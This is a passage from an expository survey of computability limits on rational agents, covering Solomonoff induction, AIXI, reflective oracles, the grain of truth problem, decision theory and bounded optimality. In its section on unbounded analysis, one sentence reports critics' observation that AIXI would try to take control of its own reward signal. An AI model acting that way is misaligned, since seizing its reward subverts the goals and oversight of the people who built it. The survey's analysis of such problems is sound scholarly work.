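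The first step also stops the system from proving what the agent will do. If it proved that the agent takes one box, it would also prove that the agent does not take both, and the agent would then take both. Scriven reached a similar conclusion about the chooser, that true information implies no prediction. Time doesn't limit Slepnev's agent, because the oracle can check all the system's proofs in one step. Someone who assumes that the system proves only true statements can still work out that the agent takes one box.

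Without an oracle, the agent would have to limit the length of the proofs it searches, and Slepnev objects that nothing in the universe's code determines what that limit should be. If it searched without a limit, it might find a misleading proof before a useful one.

Dekel and Gul would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. They accept that a good predictor would foresee this and leave the second box empty. But they think one can't keep assuming the predictor is right while considering a different choice. This objection is reasonable if the predictor's accuracy is just an assumption about how people behave. But in Slepnev's universe, the prediction and the choice are outputs of the same program, so they agree whatever the program does.

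The same reasoning leads two copies of the agent to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, because the system can prove that both will make the same move. When the players have different programs or different payoffs, there may be no proof of what follows from each action, and the agent gives up at the second step. Slepnev wrote that he had no good solution for such games.

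## Agents that weigh every computable environment

Unlike a player who can read the opponent's program, most decision-makers don't know what they face. They may not know the rules of the game, or even whether there is an opponent. With enough computing speed, a player could consider every possibility that a program can describe, give each one a probability, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed how to assign the probabilities in 1964, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter added the choice of policy in 2000.

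### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far. Imagine tossing a fair coin to write a program, one bit at a time, and running it on a fixed universal machine, which can imitate any other machine. Solomonoff's prior, *M*, gives each string *x* the probability that the output starts with *x*. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, write it as

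*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum covers every program *p* whose output starts with *x*, and |*p*| is the length of *p* in bits. Only the bits that the machine has read by the time it has written *x* count as part of *p*. The coin produces a given program of |*p*| bits with probability 2^(−|*p*|), so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of its weight. After *x*, the probability that the next bit is 1 is *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*).

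This predictor makes few mistakes on any sequence that a program can output. If a program of *K* bits outputs the sequence, that program alone contributes 2^(−*K*) to *M*(*x*) for every start *x* of the sequence, so *M*(*x*) never falls below 2^(−*K*). But *M*(*x*) is at most the product of the probabilities that the predictor gave to the successive bits of *x*. That product falls by at least half each time the predictor gives the actual next bit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most *K* times.

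Programs can also describe random sources, such as a biased coin. Suppose the shortest description of the source has *K* bits. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that if we square the error in the predicted probability of a 1 and add up the squares over the whole infinite sequence, the expected total is at most about 0.35 × *K*. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the expected total is at most 347, so the prediction is off by more than 0.1 in fewer than 34,700 rounds on average.

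### Putnam's diagonal objection

In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against any universal method of prediction that a program could carry out. Take any program *P* that always gives a probability for the next bit. Like the evader in matching pennies, another program can run *P* on the bits so far and write the bit that *P* considers less likely, or 0 if both are equally likely. *P* then never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. (If *P* only approximates its probabilities, checking them to within 0.01 keeps this figure at or below 0.51.)

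Solomonoff's predictor makes only finitely many such mistakes on any sequence that a program can write, so Putnam's argument shows that no program computes its predictions. A program can only approximate *M*(*x*) from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−|*p*|) whenever it finds another program *p* whose output starts with *x*, but it has no general way to determine whether a program that has written nothing so far will contribute later. Functions that a program can approximate in this way are called lower semicomputable. A program estimates the prediction *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*) by dividing one rising estimate by another, so the result may go up and down. It converges to the right value, which makes the predictions limit computable, but nobody can tell when it is close.

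One reply to Putnam is therefore that a universal predictor exists if we accept predictions that a program can only approximate. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg argued in 2019 that this reply fails, because diagonalisation also defeats predictors of this kind. A program with a level-1 halting oracle can compute Solomonoff's predictions and write a sequence that goes against every one of them, which the predictor never learns. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, notes that the same problem arises with any deterministic oracle. If all programs may consult the oracle, the best predictor for what they can approximate from below needs a stronger oracle, as in the hierarchy of halting oracles.

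The predictor can also miss a simple pattern in a sequence that no program can generate. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, whose result Kusum describes, constructed a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it. They used the predictor's forecasts to choose the odd-numbered bits. The probability that the predictor assigns to the correct even-numbered bit is still clearly below 1 infinitely often.

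### From prediction to action

Hutter's agent, AIXI, chooses actions as well as predicting. In round *k* it takes an action *a*k and receives a percept *e*k, which consists of an observation and a reward *r*k between 0 and 1. An environment *ν* is a rule that gives the probability *ν*(*e*1…*e*k ‖ *a*1…*a*k) of each series of percepts, given the actions. AIXI combines all the environments into one:

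*ξ*(*e*1…*e*k ‖ *a*1…*a*k) = Σ_*ν* 2^(−*K*(*ν*)) × *ν*(*e*1…*e*k ‖ *a*1…*a*k)

It then follows a policy *π* that maximises

*V*(*π*) = Σ_*k* *γ*(*k*) × Σ_(*e*1…*e*k) *r*k × *ξ*(*e*1…*e*k ‖ *a*1…*a*k)

- *K*(*ν*) is the length of the shortest description of the environment *ν*, so simple environments get more weight.
- *ξ* is the weighted sum of all environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below.
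- *a*1…*a*k are the actions that the policy *π* takes as the percepts arrive.
- *γ*(*k*) is the weight of round *k*. The weights have a finite sum, as they do with discounting.
- The inner sum covers every possible series of *k* percepts and multiplies the reward in round *k* by the probability of that series.

AIXI chooses its actions by backward induction from some distant round, averaging over percepts. An opponent needs no special treatment, because it is part of the environment. As the game goes on, environments that gave the actual percepts a low probability lose influence.

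The list must include environments that may stop sending percepts, because no program can list exactly the ones that never stop. The probabilities of the next percept may therefore add up to less than 1, and the shortfall can be interpreted as the probability that the environment ends.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, give an argument like Putnam's to show that no program can play AIXI's policy:

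1. Suppose a program could. Another program could then run an environment that pays nothing while the agent does what AIXI would do, and pays 1 in every round after the agent first does anything else.
2. This environment is computable, so AIXI gives it some positive weight *w*.
3. AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy. In this environment, the reward it expects from continuing therefore sinks towards zero.
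4. The environment predicted every percept so far with certainty, so its weight has not fallen. On a scale where a reward of 1 in every remaining round is worth 1, AIXI must value a deviation at *w* or more. Once it values continuing at less than *w*, it should deviate, which contradicts the assumption that it is following its own policy.

### Ties, endings and the prior

How far AIXI is from being computable depends on whether it must be exactly optimal. For a policy, the question is whether it takes a given action after a given history. A question is Delta_*n* if it is both Sigma_*n* and Pi_*n* in the arithmetical hierarchy. Delta_1 questions are the decidable ones. Delta_2 questions are the limit computable ones, which a level-1 halting oracle can settle. Delta_3 questions may need a level-2 oracle. A question is "hard" for a level if it is at least as hard as every question at that level.

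| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | Epsilon-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Delta_2 | Delta_1 |
| Knows its environment, which may end | Delta_3; Pi_2-hard in some environments | Delta_2 |
| AIXI, as defined above | Delta_3; Sigma_1-hard for some universal machines | Delta_2 |
| AIXI, Hutter's original definition with an infinite horizon | Delta_4; Pi_2-hard for some universal machines | Delta_3; Pi_2-hard for some universal machines |

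In the first row, the only difficulty is ties. Cutting the game off at a distant round gives an epsilon-optimal policy in a known computable environment, just as it did against a known program. But a player that insists on the best action and keeps calculating until one comes out ahead will never move if two actions are exactly equal, which is how Hedges's search got stuck. Either action would do, but determining that they are tied is hard and raises the level by one.

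The prior adds another level. The program's estimates of *ξ* rise towards their limits as it discovers more about each environment, and AIXI has to divide one such estimate by another to predict what comes next. It can therefore compute an action's value only in the limit, even if it looks just one round ahead.

The infinite horizon causes problems only in the original definition, which values the first *m* rounds by counting only the histories that last for all *m* rounds, and then lets *m* grow. An agent that follows this definition ignores rewards from any history in which the environment ends. Leike and Hutter give the example of an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the environment, while the other gives a tiny reward once and nothing afterwards, but the environment continues forever. The original AIXI would choose the second action. The formula for *V* above counts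 every reward in the round it arrives. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can then only raise the estimated value, so the infinite horizon no longer adds a level.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is not limit computable but that, with the corrected definition, epsilon-optimal versions of it are. The result for epsilon-optimal versions holds for every universal machine. The claim that AIXI itself is not limit computable is firmly established for the original definition and some universal machines, because AIXI is then Pi_2-hard and no limit computable policy can be. Leike and Hutter repeat this claim for the corrected definition, but the lower bound they list for AIXI itself is only Sigma_1-hardness, which a limit computable policy could meet. Their stronger bound applies to agents in certain known environments that may end.

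Yitz's laptop could compute any stage of the approximation to an epsilon-optimal AIXI in a minute, but the user still would not know which stage is late enough.

### The grain of truth problem

AIXI considers every opponent that a program could simulate. But no program can compute AIXI itself, so if two of them meet, each faces an environment it may not have considered. A player that can find the best policy against a whole class of opponents is usually too powerful to belong to that class. If we add the player's policy to the class, the best policy against the larger class may again lie outside it.

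This matters because of a theorem that Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) sets out its conditions. The players repeat the same game forever, and each knows its own payoffs and sees everyone's moves. Each has separate beliefs about every opponent's strategy and plays a best response to those beliefs. The players need not know one another's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

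The remaining condition is that no player rules out what actually happens. Each player can meet it by giving the others' true strategies any positive probability, which Kalai and Lehrer called a grain of truth. The players then learn to predict one another. For any positive epsilon, they eventually play almost as they would in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than epsilon by switching strategies.

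Some small classes of policies contain a grain of truth. One such class in the repeated prisoner's dilemma consists of the policies that cooperate until some round *t*, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. It also includes the policy with no such *t*, which defects only after the opponent does. A player that is sure its opponent uses one of these policies will cooperate until it expects the opponent to defect soon and then defect forever, which is also a policy in the class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that adding tit-for-tat breaks this property, because a best response to the larger class no longer belongs to it.

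At the other extreme, the class of all strategies contains every best response. But it is too large to fit in a numbered list, so no prior can give every member a positive probability. The grain of truth problem is to find a rich class between these extremes.

Nachbar, whose work on near-best replies came up earlier, proved in 1997 and 2005 that no class can meet four natural conditions in games like matching pennies. Wyeth and colleagues list them:

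- **Learnability.** The players learn to predict each other's moves.
- **Caution and symmetry.** If a policy is in the class, so are simple variations of it, such as the policy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity.** For any policy in the class that randomises, the class also has a deterministic policy that only makes moves the first policy makes with more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player always has an epsilon-best response in the class.

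The conflict is easiest to see when the pursuer's policy is deterministic. By symmetry, the evader's class contains a policy that always shows the opposite side, so the pursuer loses every round. If the pursuer can learn to predict this evader, it could do much better by switching policies, so its original policy was not close to a best response. Randomising does not avoid the problem, because purity means that for every randomising policy in the class, there is also a deterministic one that is open to the same attack.

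Dean Foster and Peyton Young found another obstacle in 2001. Suppose we add small random amounts, drawn from a continuous range, to the payoffs in matching pennies. A rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly the same expected payoff, and with probability 1 the changes prevent such ties, so the players stop randomising. If they could still predict each other, the loser of each round would have foreseen the loss and chosen the other side, so the players can't be both rational and good at prediction.

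### Oracles that answer some questions at random

An oracle can let players predict one another as equals if it may sometimes answer at random. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) defines an oracle that answers queries about programs that can themselves toss coins and consult the same oracle. Each query is about whether a program *T* outputs 1 with a probability greater than a fraction *p*. The oracle must answer "yes" if the probability is greater than *p* and "no" if it is less. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with a fresh random choice for each query.

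A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

In matching pennies, suppose the pursuer asks whether the evader shows heads with a probability above 1/2, then shows heads if the answer is "yes" and tails if it is "no". The evader asks the same question about the pursuer, but shows tails after "yes" and heads after "no".

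1. If the evader's probability of heads is above 1/2, the oracle tells the pursuer "yes" and the pursuer always shows heads. The oracle then tells the evader "yes", so the evader always shows tails, which is a contradiction.
2. If the evader's probability is below 1/2, the pursuer always shows tails. The evader then hears "no" and always shows heads, which is also a contradiction.
3. The evader's probability is therefore exactly 1/2. Since the evader shows heads only after "no", the oracle must be giving it random answers, and it may do so only if the pursuer's probability is also exactly 1/2.

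Both players behave as if tossing fair coins, although neither program contains an instruction to toss one. Each is therefore playing a best response. The diagonal strategy of predicting the pursuer and showing the opposite side fails because there is no definite side to predict. The evader can measure the pursuer's probability as precisely as it likes by varying *p*, but it can't find out which random answer the pursuer will receive.

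The method extends to other games. Suppose a player has two moves, 0 and 1, and scales its payoffs to lie between 0 and 1. It asks the oracle about a program that outputs 1 with probability (*u*1 − *u*0 + 1)/2, where *u*1 and *u*0 are the expected payoffs of moves 1 and 0. This probability is above 1/2 exactly when move 1 is better. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that players who choose this way always play a Nash equilibrium. They also proved that every Nash equilibrium of such a game comes from some reflective oracle, so if a game has several, the choice of oracle determines which one the players reach. They used a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that reflective oracles exist.

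That proof doesn't give a way to find a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues constructed one that is limit computable. A program lists all the questions and, at stage *k*, guesses the oracle's probability of "yes" for each of the first *k*, rounded to a multiple of 2^(−*k*). It runs the programs in those questions for *k* steps to check whether the guesses are consistent so far, and backtracks if they aren't. At each stage the program has only finitely many guesses to try, so it revises each one finitely often, and the guesses converge to a reflective oracle.

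It follows that a reflective oracle need not solve the halting problem. Suppose some program could use any reflective oracle to solve it. Given the limit computable reflective oracle, the program could then calculate how that oracle would answer about a program of our choice, instead of querying it. A liar program that used this method would always get a definite prediction about itself and do the opposite, which is impossible.

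### A class that contains its own best replies

Leike and colleagues used reflective oracles to solve the grain of truth problem. They defined a class containing everything that programs with access to one fixed reflective oracle can play or simulate, including all computable strategies. They proved that a player who puts a suitable prior on this class has a best policy in the same class.

The oracle removes the two difficulties that remained for AIXI. To choose between two actions, the player asks the kind of question described above. If the actions are tied, the oracle picks one at random, so the player never has to determine whether there is a tie. The oracle also extends the definition to programs that may never stop. It treats the missing probability as belonging to one output or the other, consistently across all its answers. The prior over all these programs then gives proper probabilities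 that a program with the same oracle can compute.

The 2016 solution mostly concerns players who don't know what game they are in, and such players need more than a grain of truth. A Bayesian player may believe that any departure from its current policy will lead to zero reward forever. It then never experiments, so it never discovers its mistake. In one example, the pursuer in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, while the evader always shows heads. The pursuer wins two thirds of the rounds and the evader one third, so if both hold this belief, neither thinks changing is worth the risk. They can continue like this forever, even though each could win every round by changing.

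Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. Each player draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, and then draws again, which makes it explore enough to learn. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this in any computable game, then for any epsilon, the probability that each is playing an epsilon-best response tends to 1. The strategies can be limit computable. The result covers only the situations the players reach, since they never learn what would have happened elsewhere.

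In Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, the players know the game and maximise their expected reward. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to this problem, and they supplied the proof. If the repeated game is computable and every player's prior covers all strategies that programs with the shared oracle can play, the players almost surely come to play approximately as in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round will each show heads about half the time.

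Purely rational players end up randomising, even though a Bayesian player always has a deterministic best response. To play one, the player would have to break exact ties without the oracle's random answers, which programs with the oracle typically can't do.

The class avoids Nachbar's theorem by violating purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a policy that, in round *t*, queries the oracle for what program number *t* would do after the current history and does the opposite. Every deterministic policy in the class has a number on the list, and in the round with that number the constructed policy makes a move that the deterministic one certainly would not. Diagonalisation usually shows that something is missing from a class, but here it shows that the class is rich enough to avoid the theorem.

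Foster and Young's theorem still applies if the payoffs may change by arbitrary real numbers. The new result assumes computable payoffs, which lets the oracle adjust the players' beliefs so that two actions are worth exactly the same.

The strongest assumption is that all the players consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this critical and find it hard to justify, though they speculate that it might suit members of a common culture. Much of the players' coordination comes from the shared oracle, which determines in advance how their beliefs about one another fit together. Limit computability does not remove the assumption. Players could run the same approximation to the oracle, but they would not know when its answers had become accurate enough.

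### Predictors that include themselves

A player in this class can also predict its own behaviour. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) give an agent beliefs about whole universes, each containing the agent and everyone else. They use reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among those the agent considers possible.

Such an agent may take its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to make the same move and therefore cooperates. The prior supports this reasoning, because a universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run separate programs. Slepnev's agents also reach cooperation, by finding proofs about their shared program.

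Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is approximately the best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices are correlated with those of others. This need not be a Nash equilibrium, since it can involve mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Wyeth and colleagues' players, by contrast, form separate beliefs about each opponent's strategy and don't treat their own choices as evidence about it. The shared oracle therefore doesn't determine whether copies should cooperate, which depends on how a player evaluates its options.

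Kusum returned to pure prediction and showed that, with a reflective oracle, a version of Solomonoff's predictor belongs to its own class of hypotheses. It can therefore learn that every even-numbered bit repeats the one before, whatever determines the other bits. One hypothesis copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd-numbered bits and applies the rule to the rest. A program with the oracle can compute those forecasts, so this hypothesis is in the class and has some positive weight. Each time the predictor gives the correct even-numbered bit a probability of 1/2 or less, the probability it assigns to the whole sequence falls by at least a factor of two relative to the hypothesis's. The hypothesis's weight limits how far this ratio can fall, so this happens only finitely often. A similar argument shows that the predictor's probability for the correct even-numbered bit tends to 1. The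 ordinary predictor lacks this guarantee because the same hypothesis, built from its forecasts, may not be in its class.

Kusum also proved that the new predictor is well calibrated on every sequence. For example, if it keeps giving a probability of around 70% that the next bit is a one, about 70% of those bits are ones in the long run. This holds even if an adversary chooses the bits.

Putnam's construction gives a different result against this predictor. The program meant to defy the predictor asks the oracle whether the predictor gives 1 a probability above 1/2, then writes 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. This program also belongs to the predictor's class, so the squared errors in the predictor's forecasts must have a finite expected sum. But whenever the forecast is not exactly 1/2, the program is certain to write the less likely bit, and the squared error is more than 1/4.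 With probability 1, this happens only finitely often, so from some point on every forecast is exactly 1/2 and the program writes bits at random.

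## Whether an ideal of rationality has to be computable

No program can play AIXI's policy exactly, and no program can replace the reflective oracle that lets players predict one another as equals. Theorists still use both to model rational agents. Whether that makes sense depends on whether an ideal of rationality is meant only to measure how far real players fall short of it or also to guide them.

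### Any function that does best

Classical game theory counts any rule that assigns moves to histories as a strategy, whether or not a program can produce the moves. A rational player uses whichever strategy does best. *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning* (2021) calls this perfect rationality, since it requires only that an optimal rule exists. Calculative rationality also requires a program that provably computes the optimal action in every state.

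In Rabin's game, a perfectly rational B always names a number that puts the sum outside the set S. No program can always do this, so perfectly rational play is not computable. The advice "put the sum outside S" describes a winning move without giving B a way to find one.

A forum post, *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, turns this into an objection. Suppose we ask a perfectly rational agent which programs halt, and reward it more for right answers than for wrong ones. It will always answer correctly, so it works as a halting oracle. The post then asks which program such an agent would choose if it had to delegate its decisions to one.

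An agent choosing a program for this quiz may have no best choice. Suppose the questions come at random, each has some chance of coming up, and a right answer earns $1. Every program gets at least one question wrong or never answers it. Adding the right answer to a table at the start of the program raises its expected winnings, so every program has a better one. A large enough table brings the expected winnings as close to $1 as the agent likes. But if an opponent reads the program before choosing the question, the table doesn't help, because the opponent can pick a question that the program still fails to answer correctly.

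The classical standard is still useful for measuring how far programs fall short. Against Fortnow and Whang's opponent, the best possible average is 4, but no program averages more than 2.5. Someone who counted only programs as strategies could not describe that gap. But the gap comes from the game, and it would be odd to call a program irrational for missing an average that no program can reach.

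### Ideals that a program can approximate

Leike and Hutter want an ideal that can guide research, so they require a perfect agent to be limit computable. They require this because ordinary programs can't approximate anything higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. A limit computable function has an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any moment to get a preliminary answer.

Epsilon-optimal versions of AIXI meet this requirement. Leike and Hutter don't consider settling for epsilon-optimality much of a sacrifice, because epsilon can shrink as the game goes on, so that the loss tends to zero. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike applied the same requirement to agents that seek information instead of reward. With a finite horizon, these agents also have limit computable epsilon-optimal policies.

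But B's winning strategy in Rabin's game is also limit computable. Suppose A opens with 100. B's program starts with the reply 0 and lists the members of S. Whenever the sum for its current reply appears on the list, it moves to the next reply whose sum hasn't appeared. At most 99 of the possible sums are in S, so the program changes its reply at most 99 times and then keeps a winning one forever.

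But B must eventually name a number. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is an ordinary program for B, and every such program loses to some opening. By contrast, a player who wants a near-best reply to a known program in a discounted game can calculate in advance how many rounds to search. An approximation needs some such bound on its error to guide a single move, and limit computability doesn't provide one.

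The approximations may also lack the property that made the ideal attractive. Critics object that Solomonoff's predictor depends on the choice of universal machine, and its defenders reply that different choices lead to the same predictions in the long run. Critics also object that no program can compute the predictor, and defenders reply that computable approximations exist. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because different computable approximations do not always converge.

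Putnam's argument suggests that two computable predictors can disagree forever, because the second can include among its hypotheses the sequence that defies the first and become almost certain of every bit. Limit computability concerns what happens when a program spends more and more time on one history, but a real predictor has only a finite time for each bit before the next arrives. Neth concludes that defenders must either give up universal convergence or accept an ideal that can't guide anyone's inferences.

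Wyeth and colleagues use limit computability more modestly. They think it is at least distantly plausible that the grain of truth property describes people's beliefs and strategies, because some reflective oracles, though not all, are limit computable.

### Solving a problem on an impossible computer

Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues defend a third approach, *unbounded analysis*, in an encyclopedia entry. The analyst works out what a program would do on an impossibly large computer, or sometimes with an oracle. If someone can't write a program that solves a problem even with these resources, they don't yet understand what work the problem requires.

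The main example is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine. He correctly argued that it hid a human operator. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last, whereas a player may answer a chess move in many ways. Shannon's search overcomes this difficulty by considering every answer. The computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion, only 47 years after Shannon described this search, but a faster computer would not have helped Poe, because he lacked the idea of a search tree.

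The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has used the same approach to choose research problems in AI. One such problem is how to program a computer the size of Jupiter, connected to factories, to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody knows how. The known brute-force method, which works like AIXI, treats each possible environment as a black box, so it can't count the carbon atoms in a predicted future. MIRI wants to find the concepts that are missing here, as the game tree was once missing for chess. It doesn't expect anyone to run the resulting algorithm, just as Deep Blue never searched the whole game tree.

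Exact definitions also make criticism easier. When critics pointed out that AIXI would try to take control of its own reward signal, nobody could reply that the definition meant something else.

The entry acknowledges several pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so mistakes may go unnoticed longer. An analyst may write a symbol for "the ideal goodness of a chess move" without noticing that nothing defines it. If an agent might damage its own hardware, an analyst may also add a term for the value of such effects to the formula without giving any way to calculate it.

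Or the analyst may assume away the difficult part. Suppose we want to know how an agent could trust a successor it builds to pursue the same goals. The problem looks easy if the agent can simulate the successor exactly, but the agent must then be larger than its successor, so each generation has to be weaker than the last. Lewis and Richardson's predictor and chooser faced the same obstacle.

Rabin's game is a counterexample to the claim that anyone who can't write the program must be confused. Mathematicians know exactly why B can win and why no program can always do so. The program is easy to write with a halting oracle, so the test has to allow oracles if people who understand the game are to pass it.

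The entry describes a good unbounded solution for an agent that maximises its reward, if the agent has unlimited computing power and its environment does not. Matching pennies between equally powerful players breaks that condition, and giving both players a stronger halting oracle doesn't help. A reflective oracle does help, but all the players have to share it.

Some researchers in this tradition also require an unbounded algorithm to be a limit of bounded ones. Searching for a proof qualifies, because a long enough search will find any proof that exists. This condition would exclude many uses of oracles, but it doesn't guarantee that the limit performs well. Against Dargaj and Simonsen's first opponent, waiting longer before defecting always raises the player's average, but the limit of these strategies is to wait forever, which earns nothing. Discounting future payoffs rules out this kind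 of failure.

### What an oracle leaves undefined

Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, has argued that even defining a good decision is an unsolved problem. He wrote that describing how to identify the best available choice would be great progress, even if the description assumed a halting oracle, logical omniscience (knowing every consequence of what one knows) and all the truths of arithmetic. Writing a program to do something similar on a finite computer would be a second problem.

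Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, explain why the rule of calculating the expected result of each action and choosing the best is incomplete. A deterministic agent in a deterministic world will take exactly one action. To compare that action with the others, we need to define what would have happened if the agent had taken an action it was never going to take.

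Evidential decision theory treats an action as evidence and evaluates it by how good the outcome is likely to be, given that the agent takes it. This value is undefined for an action that has probability zero. The theory can also recommend costly actions. For example, an agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal will happen and can predict the agent perfectly. The researcher sends a demand for $100 million in exactly two cases: when there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or when there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The agent learns all this from the demand.

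An agent that receives the demand and follows evidential decision theory will pay. This is because there is no scandal given that it pays, and it loses $100 million, while there is a scandal given that it refuses, and it loses $150 million. But paying can't prevent a scandal. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million when there is no scandal and $150 million when there is. Its average loss is $100.2 million, compared with $0.6 million for an agent with a policy of refusing.

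Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends refusing. But it recommends paying in another of Soares and Fallenstein's examples, where the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only after predicting that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying causes the smaller loss, but an agent that would refuse even then never faces the virus.

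Neither agent has made an arithmetic error, so an oracle would not change what it does. Many decision theorists would also reject the diagnosis. They think it is rational to defect against an exact copy of oneself in a single prisoner's dilemma, since the choice can't cause the copy to cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein disagree, because the two choices must match. Slepnev's agent is one attempt at a definition, but it gives up when it can't find the proofs it needs.

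### When computation has a price

The fourth position makes limits on computing part of the standard of rationality. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a 1995 paper by Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, points out that a calculatively rational chess program picks the right move but may take 10^50 times too long. The paper proposes "bounded optimality", a standard that ranks programs instead of actions and requires an agent to run the program that does best on the available hardware.

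In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) apply the idea to games whose payoffs depend on both the players' moves and the resources their programs use. In one game, a player receives a random *n*-bit odd number and must say whether it is prime. A right answer wins $2, a wrong one loses $1,000, and declining to answer earns $1. If computing is free, the player should test the number, however long it is. If a full test costs more than $1, declining is better than testing.

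The player also has other options. The payoffs below follow from how common primes are among large odd numbers.

| Policy | Average payoff, 100 bits | Average payoff, 10,000 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Decline | $1 | $1 |
| Say "composite" without looking | About −$27 | About $1.71 |
| Say "composite" if 3 divides the number, otherwise decline | $1.33 minus the cost | $1.33 minus the cost |
| Test fully | $2 minus the cost | $2 minus the cost |

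Primes become rarer as numbers grow. Above about 2,900 bits, a player who cares only about the average payoff therefore does better by always saying "composite" than by declining, although Halpern and Pass suggest that most people would decline once the numbers get large.

A small chance of error can also be worth accepting. The player prefers using a free but unreliable test to declining if the test is wrong less than once in 1,002 times. Each round of the Miller–Rabin test, which uses random choices, is wrong at most a quarter of the time, so five independent rounds are wrong at most once in 1,024 times. If randomised tests like this are fast enough to be free and exact tests are not, a rational player uses a randomised test.

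The penalty for computation applies to a policy rather than to a single answer. If the number is prime, a program that just prints "prime" gives the best answer with no penalty. Single cases of the halting problem are easy for the same reason. Halpern and Pass therefore judge a program by its average payoff over all the numbers it might receive.

Games in which computation reduces a player's payoff don't always have an equilibrium. In one version of rock-paper-scissors, players lose 1 point for using a deterministic program and 2 for using a randomising one. Against any opponent, some fixed move does at least as well as randomising before the deduction, and the deduction is smaller, so neither player randomises in equilibrium. But if both play fixed moves, at least one could gain by switching.

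Even if a player can randomise without penalty for the first 10,000 steps and faces a large penalty afterwards, there is no exact equilibrium. A program that tosses at most *T* fair coins can produce only probabilities that are multiples of 1/2^*T*, and 1/3 isn't one. A player can get extremely close to 1/3 for each move by tossing two coins at a time, assigning three of the four results to rock, paper and scissors, and tossing again if the fourth comes up. If the player gives up after 10,000 tosses and plays rock, the result is an epsilon-equilibrium with a tiny epsilon.

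Halpern and Pass proved that an equilibrium exists if the players choose from a finite set of deterministic programs and can randomise among them without penalty. They assume that the payoffs and probabilities are computable and that each player has finitely many possible inputs. Each program then acts as one move in an ordinary finite game, which has an equilibrium by John Nash's theorem. The finite set matters, since Brand and Dowe's players could also randomise without penalty, but their game had an infinite list of programs and no equilibrium.

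Deducting points for computation can also make cooperation rational. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, backward induction leads both players to defect throughout. Halpern and Pass deduct points for using memory, but not for a program as simple as tit-for-tat. A player facing tit-for-tat could gain 2 points by defecting in the last round, but would need memory to count the rounds. With 100 rounds and a discount factor of 0.9, that gain is worth about 0.00005 points at the start. If the deduction for memory is larger than that, it is an equilibrium for both players to use tit-for-tat.

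This approach can explain too much, because any computable strategy can be made rational by assigning a high enough cost to every alternative. Halpern and Pass accept this and reply that people do keep using strategies they know aren't optimal, because switching takes effort. Still, costs that nobody has measured explain little. Halpern and Pass suggest testing the cost of memory by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they cooperate less.

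Computing time matters even when every calculation is finite. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson argues that acting as classical economics prescribes would often be intractable even for ideal agents with perfect information. Finding a Nash equilibrium is probably intractable in general two-player games, although it is easy in zero-sum games. Aaronson thinks economists who consider the existence of equilibria relevant should also consider the difficulty of finding them relevant.

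*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a related result by Modibo Camara. For many utility functions, no efficient method makes choices that both obey the axioms of rational choice and come close to maximising the function, so an agent with limited time must give up one or the other. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) notes that Camara also found that an agent can avoid this trade-off in some problems by splitting them into separate parts. This gives a computational reason for deciding one thing at a time.

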